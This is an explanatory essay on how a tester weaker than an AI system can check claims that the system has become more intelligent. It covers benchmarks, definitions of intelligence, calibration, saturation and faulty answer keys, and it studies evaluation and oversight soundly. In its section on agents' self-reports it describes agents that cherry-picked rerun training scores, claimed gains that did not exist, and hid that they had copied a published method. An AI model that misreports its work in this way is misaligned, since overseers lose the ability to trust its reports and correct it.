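# Verifying an AI system's claimed intelligence gains with tests designed by a weaker tester

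## What is claimed, what a test measures, and why a weaker tester matters

AI evaluation means finding out what an AI system can do by setting it tasks and scoring its answers. Developers rely on it when they announce that a new system is better than the last one. For most of the field's history, the people who wrote the tests could also do the tasks, but that is becoming less true. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* that in about five years the standard mathematics tests for language models (the systems behind chatbots) went from grade-school arithmetic to research problems that take experts hours or days. The job of checking a claim of greater intelligence therefore increasingly falls to a weaker tester, meaning a person, group or program that could not itself do the tasks at the level claimed for the system.

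Suppose an AI system tells the company that runs it that it revised its own code overnight and is now far more intelligent. As proof, it offers a newspaper sudoku that the old version solved in fifty seconds and the new version solves in one. An engineer checks that the solution is correct and times another run, which also takes one second. She could not have written the revised code and does not understand it. Her test confirms that the new version can solve this sudoku in one second, but not that it is far more intelligent.

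### Four claims in one

She has confirmed a speed-up on one puzzle. "Far more intelligent" is a much broader claim, and it is worth dividing into four because each part needs its own kind of evidence.

The level claim is about how able the system now is. Supporting it requires success on tasks that a less able system fails, so the sudoku doesn't help, because the old version solved it too. People often state level by comparison with humans, which requires both sides to take the same test, and often they haven't. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) re-examines SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks on which the top systems beat the human score in six. On almost every task, the systems answered the whole test while the humans answered only a sample. The sample was 500 questions out of 3,000 in one task and 100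 in another, about 3% of the total. Workers on one task earned $3.60 an hour. The top systems did score above the humans on those six tasks, but given how the humans were tested, it is doubtful that the systems were superhuman.

Breadth is the number of kinds of task the gain covers. The system picked one puzzle, which covers only one kind. A tester would want to choose the tasks and include many kinds.

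To check a claim about rate (how fast the system is improving), she needs a series of dated measurements on one scale. The invented system provides only two, which are enough to calculate a difference but not to establish a trend. In addition, the number fifty is a ratio of seconds, and the example gives no way to convert it into a ratio of intelligence.

The remaining question is what caused the gain. The system credits its own revision, but the company may have moved it to faster chips the same night, or someone may have given it a sudoku-solving program to call. To find out, the engineer needs a controlled comparison in which she runs the old and new versions on the same machines with the same tools, then undoes the revision to see whether the gain goes away. She doesn't have to understand the code to do this, but she does need access to both versions.

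### The three jobs of a tester

Most of the evidence for such claims comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks and scoring rules that its makers fix before testing the system and do not change in response to it. Each question or task is called an item. The makers keep an answer key, which may be a list of answers or a program that scores replies, and the score is usually the share of items that the system answers correctly according to the key.

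A score measures performance, which is not quite the same as capability. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) defines performance as how a system does on a particular test, and capability as whatever in the system explains that result. For example, "solved 80% of the mazes" describes performance, while "can reliably solve mazes up to a certain size" describes a capability, which should stay the same when the tester switches to harder mazes, unlike the percentage. A system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but neither may be any good if all the mazes were trivial, and two systems that both score 99% may differ a lot in ways the test cannot detect. Inferring capability from performance requires a good understanding of what makes an item hard, which a weaker tester is short on.

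Running a benchmark involves setting the task, knowing the answer, and grading the reply, and a weaker tester can go wrong at each step. A tester setting questions beyond her own ability has trouble telling a deep question from a muddled one. If she doesn't know the answer, she may write a wrong key, so correct replies lose marks. If she can't follow a reply, she may grade it on how convincing it sounds.

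These failures need not occur together, and chess is the standard example. A poor player cannot name the best move in a difficult position or predict what a strong engine will do. If he could predict every move, he could play as well as the engine. But he can recognize checkmate, and he can make the test difficult by having the engine play against last year's engine. *Vingean uncertainty*, an essay on reasoning about programs smarter than oneself, notes that the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could predict the outcome of its play better than its moves. The companion article, Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, extends the idea to systems that build successors or modify their own code. Whoever approves the new design has to do so without knowing exactly what it will do, like the engineer in the invented example.

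A long mathematical proof poses different difficulties for a weaker tester. Setting the task can be easy, since some famous unsolved problems take one line to state, but nobody has an answer key for them. A tester who cannot follow the argument also cannot judge whether it holds, because a proof has no equivalent of checkmate that she can see without understanding what came before. How much her weakness matters therefore depends on which of the jobs she can still do for the task at hand.

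### Two meanings of general intelligence

It also matters what the test is supposed to measure, because the two most relevant definitions of general intelligence differ on what would count as a gain.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collect definitions by psychologists and boil them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then make this exact. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect reward. A game fits this description, and so does an exam. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1. The intelligence of an agent π is then

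$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The formula is a weighted sum of the total reward V that the agent can expect in each environment μ that a computer could simulate. The weight halves with each extra bit in K(μ), the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with an 11-bit description has a weight of 1/2,048. Simple environments dominate the sum, though it includes infinitely many complex ones.

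Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. They argue that an intelligent agent ought to favour simple explanations, so the measure should reward agents that do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the formula.

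Nobody can compute the universal intelligence measure exactly. Confirming that a description is the shortest possible would require ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever stop. A practical test can only sample environments and estimate the measure. Legg and Veness (2011) attempt this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, which means roughly that estimates can approach the true value without the tester knowing how close they are. The description lengths also depend on which universal computer runs the programs, and switching computers can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter expect this effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant fix.

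Under this definition, a gain in intelligence means more reward across a great many environments. Deep Blue scores very low because it does superbly in one environment, which carries a small weight, and badly in nearly all the others. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions earned reward would outrank it. Computing speed does not affect the score. Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition of intelligence either superfluous or wrong. They add that a smaller brain would not make a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving more intelligent than a human. Learning from fewer attempts does raise the score, because an agent that learns early collects more reward.

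The other definition starts from an objection to measuring intelligence by task performance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can produce skill at any task they know about in advance by building in knowledge of the task, which he calls priors, or adding training data, which he calls experience. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it played a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100, and within days of getting access to it, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet considers such skill a product of intelligence, often the engineers', and a poor measure of it.

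What he proposes to measure is how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skill. Schematically, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the full formula averages this over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much one values each. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of a solution that neither the practice material nor the system's starting state supplies, so the share the system has to come up with itself. If a system arrives already able to do the task, that share is close to zero and success earns it almost nothing. All these quantities again rest on shortest-program lengths, so the exact formula is no more computable than the other one. It does give a tester practical instructions, though: use held-out tasks, which neither the system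 nor its developers could see or tune for, fix a level of skill, and compare how much practice each system needs to reach it.

If the invented system had mastered an unfamiliar kind of puzzle from two examples where the old version needed a hundred, that would be a gain in Chollet's sense. Filling in a sudoku faster would not be, because his formula leaves out time and computation, though he lists both as possible additions. So the company's fifty-fold figure, taken alone, does not count as a gain in general intelligence under either definition.

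The current test in this tradition is ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that systems face without prior practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts the moves a system needs to solve an environment on first contact and compares the count with a human baseline. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on ARC puzzles differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, but that figure compares cost and performance, which is not quite what Chollet's denominator measures.

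The two camps also disagree about scope. Chollet rejects a single absolute scale for all possible minds. He argues that human thinking is itself specialised, since people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points but worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest. He would therefore measure AI against the range of tasks that matter to humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions by performance may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while the skill-acquisition definition may be so tight that the benchmark measures a knack for one class of abstract puzzle. A tester has to state which kind of gain she is testing for before she runs the test, or the developer can choose afterwards.

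### Can anyone set an exam harder than they can grade?

A sceptic can argue, with some force, that a weaker tester can never verify a level above her own. She can grade the items she can solve, but a system well past her level gets them all right, so they don't show how far past it is. Harder items would show this, but she has no key for them, and a clever wrong answer may look better to her than a correct one. Failures don't help much either, since she can't tell whether the item was too hard or had no proper answer. She could get the key from a stronger system, but then she would have to trust its competence at a level she can't check. Marro and colleagues think evaluation can continue, but they grant that a human verifier can't rely on a model-generated answer key alone.

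The best reply is that grading often takes far less ability than solving. Anyone who can count to nine can check a finished sudoku, however hard it was to solve. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly check whether it works. Where such an easy check exists, the examiner can set problems much harder than any she could solve.

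Something similar may be possible even for the long proof. Marro and colleagues contrast confirming that all fifty pages are valid, which may be hopeless, with deciding whether one disputed step follows from the step before it. Another AI system can act as critic and search for a faulty step, so the human has to judge only the step it picks out. If the critic's objection is correct, the answer is wrong. But an answer that survives every objection isn't proven right, because better critics might still find an error.

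A sceptic can accept all these examples and still not be persuaded. Trying out a website shows that it works for the person trying it, not that it is secure. Checking gets much harder when it has to cover every possible input, especially if the maker had a reason to hide something. A good deal of what people mean by intelligence, such as making a sound ten-year plan or having a new idea in history, has no easy way to be checked. The disagreement is therefore about whether a gain on checkable tasks is evidence of a gain on the others. People who think ability is largely one general thing will expect the gain to carry over, while those who accept Chollet's point that a system can acquire skills one at a time will want direct evidence from the other tasks, where it is hard to get.

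## What the system's own report is worth

The engineer in the invented example has one piece of evidence besides the sudoku, which is that the system told her it had improved. How far this should move her depends on how often the system would have made the same announcement after a revision that did nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{gain}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{no gain}\mid\text{claim})}=\frac{P(\text{gain})}{P(\text{no gain})}\times\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{gain})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{no gain})}$$

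The left side is the odds of a real gain after she hears the claim, which equal her earlier odds multiplied by the last fraction, the likelihood ratio. If the system announces a gain after every revision, the ratio is 1 and her odds don't change. If it is nine times as likely to announce a gain after a revision that worked as after one that failed, her odds rise ninefold.

The tester needs to know the track record of whoever made the report. That may be the model, an AI agent (a model that works through a long task with tools) describing what it did, or the people who use or sell the system.

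### Models checking their own answers

A model could estimate its overall success rate accurately without being able to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A student who expects 60% on an exam and gets 60% has judged her ability well, but she may have no idea which answers were wrong. An accurate overall estimate would be enough to support a claim that the model has improved. But a tester who can't check a particular answer can trust the model's report on it only if the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

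*The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain's paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, tests whether models can pick out their own right answers. It uses 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose whole-number answers can be marked exactly. Each model answered each problem eight times and then chose among its own answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 47 problems (54.7%) but chose a correct one on only 36 (41.9%), so on 11 problems it chose a wrong answer despite having produced a correct one.

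The model's judgment still helped. Jain calculates that it recovered 36% of the "headroom". If headroom means the gap between an average single answer and a perfect choice among the eight, then an average answer was right about 35% of the time, and choosing raised this to 42%. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of the headroom.

Jain also concludes that the shortfall grows with capability, since the model that was better at producing answers had the larger absolute gap. If so, self-reports would miss more where a weaker tester depends on them most. But two models are weak evidence of a trend, and *Mind the Gap* (2024) seems at first to point the other way. It compared several model families and found that, with a suitable checking method, the relative benefit of self-checking rose steadily with the computation used in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training).

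The two results are compatible because "gap" means the improvement from checking in *Mind the Gap*, while in Jain's paper it means the right answers that checking still misses. Suppose a small model scores 30% with an average answer, 35% when it chooses among its answers and 45% with perfect choices, while a larger model scores 40%, 50% and 65%. Choosing adds ten points for the larger model and five for the small one, but the larger model also falls further short of perfect choices, by fifteen points instead of ten.

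Voting among the answers is another way to choose. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that the most common answer was right more often than an average one on three of its test datasets. Voting did not close the gap in Jain's experiment because the answers were too scattered. Voting can only work when the right answer is the most common one, and on the hardest problems the right answer often won't be.

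*Hard2Verify* (2025) had models mark solutions to open-ended mathematics problems step by step. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.86% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.09% of those in solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5. It was also worse at catching wrong steps in its own work than in any other model's. Favouritism may explain some of this, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with the errors in Gemini's solutions, so perhaps those errors were as hard for Gemini to spot as for other models.

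A tester who adds her own judgment to the self-report, or that of a weaker model she trusts, may make it less reliable. In Jain's experiment, a stronger outside model improved the choice by 3.5 percentage points and a weaker one made it 2.3 points worse. On 86 problems, that is three gained and two lost, which could easily be luck. But *Mind the Gap* found the same pattern, with checking by a different model helping more as the checker's ability rose and less as the solver's did. If the tester can't do the problems, she is probably better off looking for a mechanical check than overruling the model on intuition.

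### Agents describing their own work

An agent chooses which of its many decisions to mention in its report. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, compared such reports with what the agents had done. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which two agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently found. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model on feedback from its own earlier mistakes, and neither agent's model had seen the paper that introduced it. Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is an hour on one of the processors used to train AI), cut off their internet access, and asked for a new method that would beat a strong existing one.

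On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar wall-clock time. Even this smaller improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up claimed one.

Owen and Bye threw out part of both agents' scores because the agents had repeated almost identical training runs when progress stalled. Training involves chance, so identical runs get different scores, and someone who reports only the best run can seem to have improved a method without changing it. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average beat the mean by about 1.5 points. Both agents recognised in their transcripts that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described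 its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are copies of the model saved during training. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

The write-ups described the agents' mechanisms in detail, but not how little the mechanisms did or how much of them came from existing work. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly, and only for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out. A tester who checked every sentence might have found nothing false. She would have done better to ask for a list of all the training runs with their scores, because she wouldn't need research talent to notice that a method had been run ten times but only one result reported.

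A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score, but its report was misleading about the cause. Its training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra built its method from a partial copy of SDPO and searched the starting code for that name, but its report didn't mention SDPO or any other source. The score was evidence of some skill at carrying out an idea, but poor evidence that Astra could have come up with it.

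The comparison covers one task and one human paper, which was a published success. Most human teams with the same budget would probably fall short of it too, so "15% of the human gain" may be a harsh measure of the agents' ability. Even so, the write-ups made the agents' work look better and more original than it was.

Agents were more candid in other experiments. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a project in which 936 agents produced 936 studies over 12 weeks and criticised each other's work in chat rooms. In a blind comparison with human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher on how well their claims fitted their evidence. Agents routinely corrected themselves in public, and one retracted its main result before anyone asked. But when reviewers judged manuscripts by the text alone, agents often overstated null findings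 (results that show no effect) and overlooked errors in their code. Even with these more candid agents, reviews that ran the code and data caught flaws that text-only AI reviews had missed.

Agents can also notice a problem and carry on regardless. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both results. The agents' own automated reviews had raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but the agents added caveats and continued in the same direction. The original authors knew they were reading AI-generated papers and may have preferred their own approach, so they were not entirely neutral judges. Still, a tester could learn a lot from such self-reviews, so she should ask for them along with the paper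 and read them first.

None of this makes an agent's claim to have finished a job reliable. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

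### People who use the system or sell it

In the spring of 2025, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, ran a randomised trial to test how well people who work with AI every day can judge whether it helps them. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, a detailed account of the trial, 16 experienced developers on large open-source software projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. They estimated how long each task would take before a random draw determined whether they could use AI tools on it, so any general optimism affected both groups of tasks equally.

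The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. It had made them 19% slower.

Second Thoughts addresses the obvious objections. Developers used the tools in 84% of the screen recordings for tasks where AI was allowed. If they had been working extra hard without AI to beat it, the slowdown would probably have faded as the novelty wore off, and it didn't. The trial could not be blind, because developers know whether they are using an assistant. In many tasks, developers experimented with AI or used it as much as possible, and the slowdown was smaller where they used it as they normally would.

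The tools were mainly Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind the models of late 2026. The 19% figure therefore applies to early-2025 tools used by people who already knew their projects well. The misjudgment is more worrying for a tester today, because better tools don't obviously make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without them. These developers had done the work themselves and reported their own hours, yet they still misjudged whether the tools had sped them up or slowed them down.

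METR later surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, this time asking about speed and value separately. A researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week, but if she would never have spent a week on it, her gain in value is much smaller than her gain in speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Three differently worded questions about the value of the work gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents also put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times. METR's trial had measured a slowdown that spring, though in different people and in speed rather than value.

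The 2026 answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, gave lower figures than any other group. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain in value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and is confident that both were overstating. Only about 2% of the people it approached by email replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Most answers were consistent with each other, but METR points out that this can't show whether people's impressions match reality.

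Asking people what they would give up to keep the tools helps only a little with this. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep them for a month, and OpenAI's researchers said they would trade 30% of their team's computing power to keep coding agents for three months, but neither group had to give anything up. METR suggests a version in which respondents have some chance of actually losing access for a month, which would give them a reason to answer carefully.

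Companies sometimes base important conclusions on this kind of evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's argument, in its February 2026 risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated, meaning the best systems scored too near the top to be told apart. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's trial also had 16 developers, and their self-assessments were off by roughly forty percentage points.

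Public reports of AI contributing to research are also a biased sample. METR (2026) notes that they favour successes, which makes them hard to generalise from. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### An index that Claude helped to rate

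Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index to replace impressions with an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where it "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

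IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic produced the figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work logs, Slack messages and other internal documents and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and AI had done the work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the automation levels.

A separate copy may correct one-off errors in the first copy's reading, but not a tendency they share, such as crediting Claude with work that a person steered. The records may also give Claude too much credit, because agents presumably wrote much of what the raters read. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk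 of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

A constant bias would distort the 26% more than the rise since February, provided that Anthropic used the same rater and rules for both months. But a task counts only once it reaches AL4, and nearly all the work was already at AL3 or above by August. If much of it had been just below AL4, a modest change in how closely people directed Claude would produce a large jump in the index. People may also hand over more work because they are used to doing so, even if the model hasn't changed. The index is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic uses Claude differently than it did in February, but only indirect evidence that Claude is more capable.

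A weaker tester could check Claude's ratings with fairly little effort if Anthropic gave her access to the tasks. She doesn't need to be able to do the research to judge whether a person directed every step or only supervised. She could draw 300 of the 15,000 tasks at random and have people rate them without seeing Claude's ratings. That would estimate a share of 26% to within about five percentage points. Anthropic says it plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

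Giving one evaluator access to a company's internal data doesn't let everyone else check the findings. In November 2026 METR published an analysis of Anthropic's pace of development, based on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports that METR takes no payment for its work, though companies give it access to their models. Anthropic redacted much of the detail. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. Readers outside both organisations therefore have to trust METR's judgment, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

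### Asking for a prediction first

A self-report becomes much more useful when the tester can mark it. Before each item, she asks the system for the probability that it will get the item right, and she records the figure before any scoring. Afterwards she calculates the Brier score, the average squared distance between prediction and result:

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² across all items, where p is the stated probability of being right and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. If the true chance of success is q, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when p equals q, so exaggeration makes the expected score worse. For example, a system that states 90% for each of 100 items and gets 60 right scores 0.33. It would have scored 0.24 by stating 60% for each item, and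 0.25 by stating 50%, which requires no knowledge of its own ability.

She should also check whether the predictions differ between items. If the system states 60% for every item, its predictions are perfectly calibrated here, meaning that the stated chances match the success rate, but they don't help her decide which answers to rely on. For that, the system must give higher chances to the items it gets right than to the ones it gets wrong. Since the claim is about a gain, she should also ask for predictions about both versions. A specific prediction, such as "The new version will solve 70 of these and the old one 40", can turn out wrong, whereas "far more intelligent" is too vague to test.

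A system can make a low prediction come true by not trying, so a forecast of failure followed by failure is weak evidence of inability. Success is harder to fake: if the scoring is sound, a system that predicts it will solve 70 problems and then solves them has shown that it can.

When the tester can't mark a result herself, the value of the system's report depends on its incentives. Suppose she starts out thinking that one revision in five brings a real gain. If a disinterested reporter announces a gain after 90% of real gains and 10% of failures, its announcement should raise her estimate from 20% to 69%. Now suppose that the system's training rewarded reports that pleased people, and that it announces a gain after 95% of real gains and 80% of failures. Its announcement should raise her estimate only to 23%, because it would probably have announced a gain even if the revision had failed.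 If the same system reports a failure, her estimate should drop from 20% to about 6%, so an unforced admission of failure should count for more than a claim of success.

However, the admission has to go against the speaker's interests. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Anthropic roughly halved its estimates of AI's effect on productivity after measuring how often Claude failed at tasks. Anthropic sells Claude and has little to gain from lower estimates, so this admission deserves extra weight. The staff survey on Opus 4.6 also reported a limitation, but that limitation supported Anthropic's case that the model was low-risk, so a tester should be as skeptical of it as she would be of a boast.

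The tester can only score the system's predictions on items she can mark, but she most needs help with claims about items she can't. If the predictions stay accurate as the items get harder, she has some reason to trust the system on items slightly too hard for her to mark. But that accuracy may come from the system's familiarity with the kinds of problem that people can check, in which case it would be little evidence of how the system does on other problems.

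## Whether a fixed test can still register a gain

A tester who can't rely on the system's own report has to test it, and the easiest choice is an existing benchmark. Suppose the old version of the system scores 95% on a 100-question benchmark and the new version scores 99%. The test could have shown a gain of at most five points, however able the new version was, so the four-point gain may understate the improvement. The tester needs to know this limit before interpreting the result.

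### Finding the ceiling

Every fixed test has a ceiling, a level of ability above which it gives nearly the same score to everyone. Item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams and aptitude tests, can locate it. The method starts from a record of who answered which items correctly, and estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. In its simplest form, the Rasch or one-parameter logistic model, the chance that a test-taker of ability a answers an item of difficulty d correctly is

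$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

Ability and difficulty share one scale. A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly, and each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7.

If the old version has ability 3 and the new version has ability 5, the new version's odds of solving any given item are about seven times higher, which is a large gain. The table shows the expected scores on three tests of 100 items each. The last column is the gap between the two scores divided by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that luck alone would produce. A gap of less than about two standard errors is hard to tell from luck.

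| Difficulty of the items | Old version (ability 3) | New version (ability 5) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 99.3% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 7.4 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7 |

The first row is close to the engineer's result. Her four-point increase is what a large gain would produce on an easy test, but luck could also produce it. On items of difficulty 4, the same gain would be unmistakable. On items of difficulty 10, both versions would probably score zero, so a test can also be too hard to register a gain.

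More items would help, but slowly, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of their number. The engineer would need about 1,700 easy items to get a result as clear as the one from 100 items of difficulty 4.

The tester can work this out even if she can't solve any of the items. She estimates each item's difficulty from the results of a dozen earlier systems, then calculates how precisely the test would measure a system abler than any of them. The standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the sum of P(1 − P) over all the items, where P is the system's chance of getting an item right. On the easy test, this is about 0.5 for a system of ability 3, 1.2 for ability 5 and 3.3 for ability 7. A system of ability 7 or higher would get all 100 items right at least nine times in ten. For a claimed gain of two units, the test stops being useful around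 ability 5.

If every earlier system failed an item, the results give only a lower limit on its difficulty, and the item may be broken. The model also assumes that there is one kind of ability and that the same items are hard for all systems. A revision that made the system better at algebra but worse at geometry would violate this assumption, so the engineer should check whether the gain is similar in each subject before she trusts a single overall score.

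### When the key is wrong

The calculation also assumes the answer key is right. Suppose 5 of the 100 answers in the key are wrong. A perfect system then scores about 95%, while a system that repeats the tester's mistakes scores 100%. The engineer's rise from 95% to 99% would then mean that the new version had become better at giving wrong answers that match the key, perhaps because it had been trained on the key.

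A fixed test can miss a gain on a large scale if it marks correct answers wrong, as SWE-bench Verified shows. This widely used benchmark has 500 real programming problems and uses automatic tests to grade a system's code. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed to solve, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites the benchmark as a case where scores can level off because of faults in the test, and adds that its scores increasingly reflect whether a model saw the relevant software projects in training.

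The 59.4% means that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, are faulty. It does not apply to the 362 problems outside OpenAI's sample, since OpenAI picked the ones that looked suspicious. If the tests for the faulty problems rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score at most 84%. They presumably reject only some, so the highest score a system could earn by good programming alone is somewhere between 84% and 100%. A tester comparing two systems in that range can't tell which is better.

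A weaker tester does well to start by checking the items that strong systems fail. Items that weak systems pass and strong ones fail are even more suspicious. She can find these items by sorting a spreadsheet, and then pay an expert to review only a few.

However, this finds only the keys that reject good answers, because a key that accepts bad ones produces no failures to investigate. METR's *Notes* include a study of test-passing solutions that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified problems. The software's maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of them. Maintainers can turn down working code for other reasons, so this doesn't mean that half the solutions were wrong, but passing the tests was clearly a lower standard than writing code the maintainers would merge.

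Even professional testers make many of these mistakes. When METR (2026) revised the 170 tasks it uses to measure AI agents, it dropped 15 and rewrote the definitions of another 40, together nearly a third of the set. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, loopholes that let agents score without doing the task, and scoring errors.

### How often benchmarks run out

Akhtar and colleagues measured how common saturation is among 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which appear regularly in the reports of the major AI developers. For each benchmark they took the five best scores and divided the gap between the first and the fifth by its standard error, much as in the table above. They then turned this ratio, R, into a saturation index:

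$$S=e^{-R^2}$$

The index is close to 1 when luck could explain the whole gap and close to 0 when the gap is many times larger than luck could explain. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were classed as highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of these were at 0.9 or above.

The "nearly half" figure depends on how the standard error is calculated. Some of the benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items, and to keep these from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root, so a test of 100 items counts as if it had ten. If five systems took the easy test from the table and their scores ranged from 95.3% to 99.3%, the index would be 0.73, which is high. If all 100 items counted, it would be 0.04, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every item in their own data, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (the rank correlation was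 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the "nearly half" figure.

A test can also have a high index without being too easy, for example when five systems all score about 30%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and admit it is often hard to distinguish from saturation because nobody has a good estimate of the highest score a benchmark allows. A stagnant test may start to separate systems again when a better kind of model appears.

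The two most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its size. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age did predict saturation in a regression that controlled for the other properties. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower index when the standard error is smaller, and more items reduce the standard error.

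Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that test makers should not rely on secrecy alone, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show much. Benchmarks built by experts held up better than others of similar age. The 43% figure may be the most useful one for the engineer, because it means that picking a recent benchmark is hardly better than a coin toss, so she has to check the one she wants to use.

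### Time horizons and the sixteen-hour limit

A percentage can't go above 100, so METR reports its results as a time horizon, which can keep rising. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

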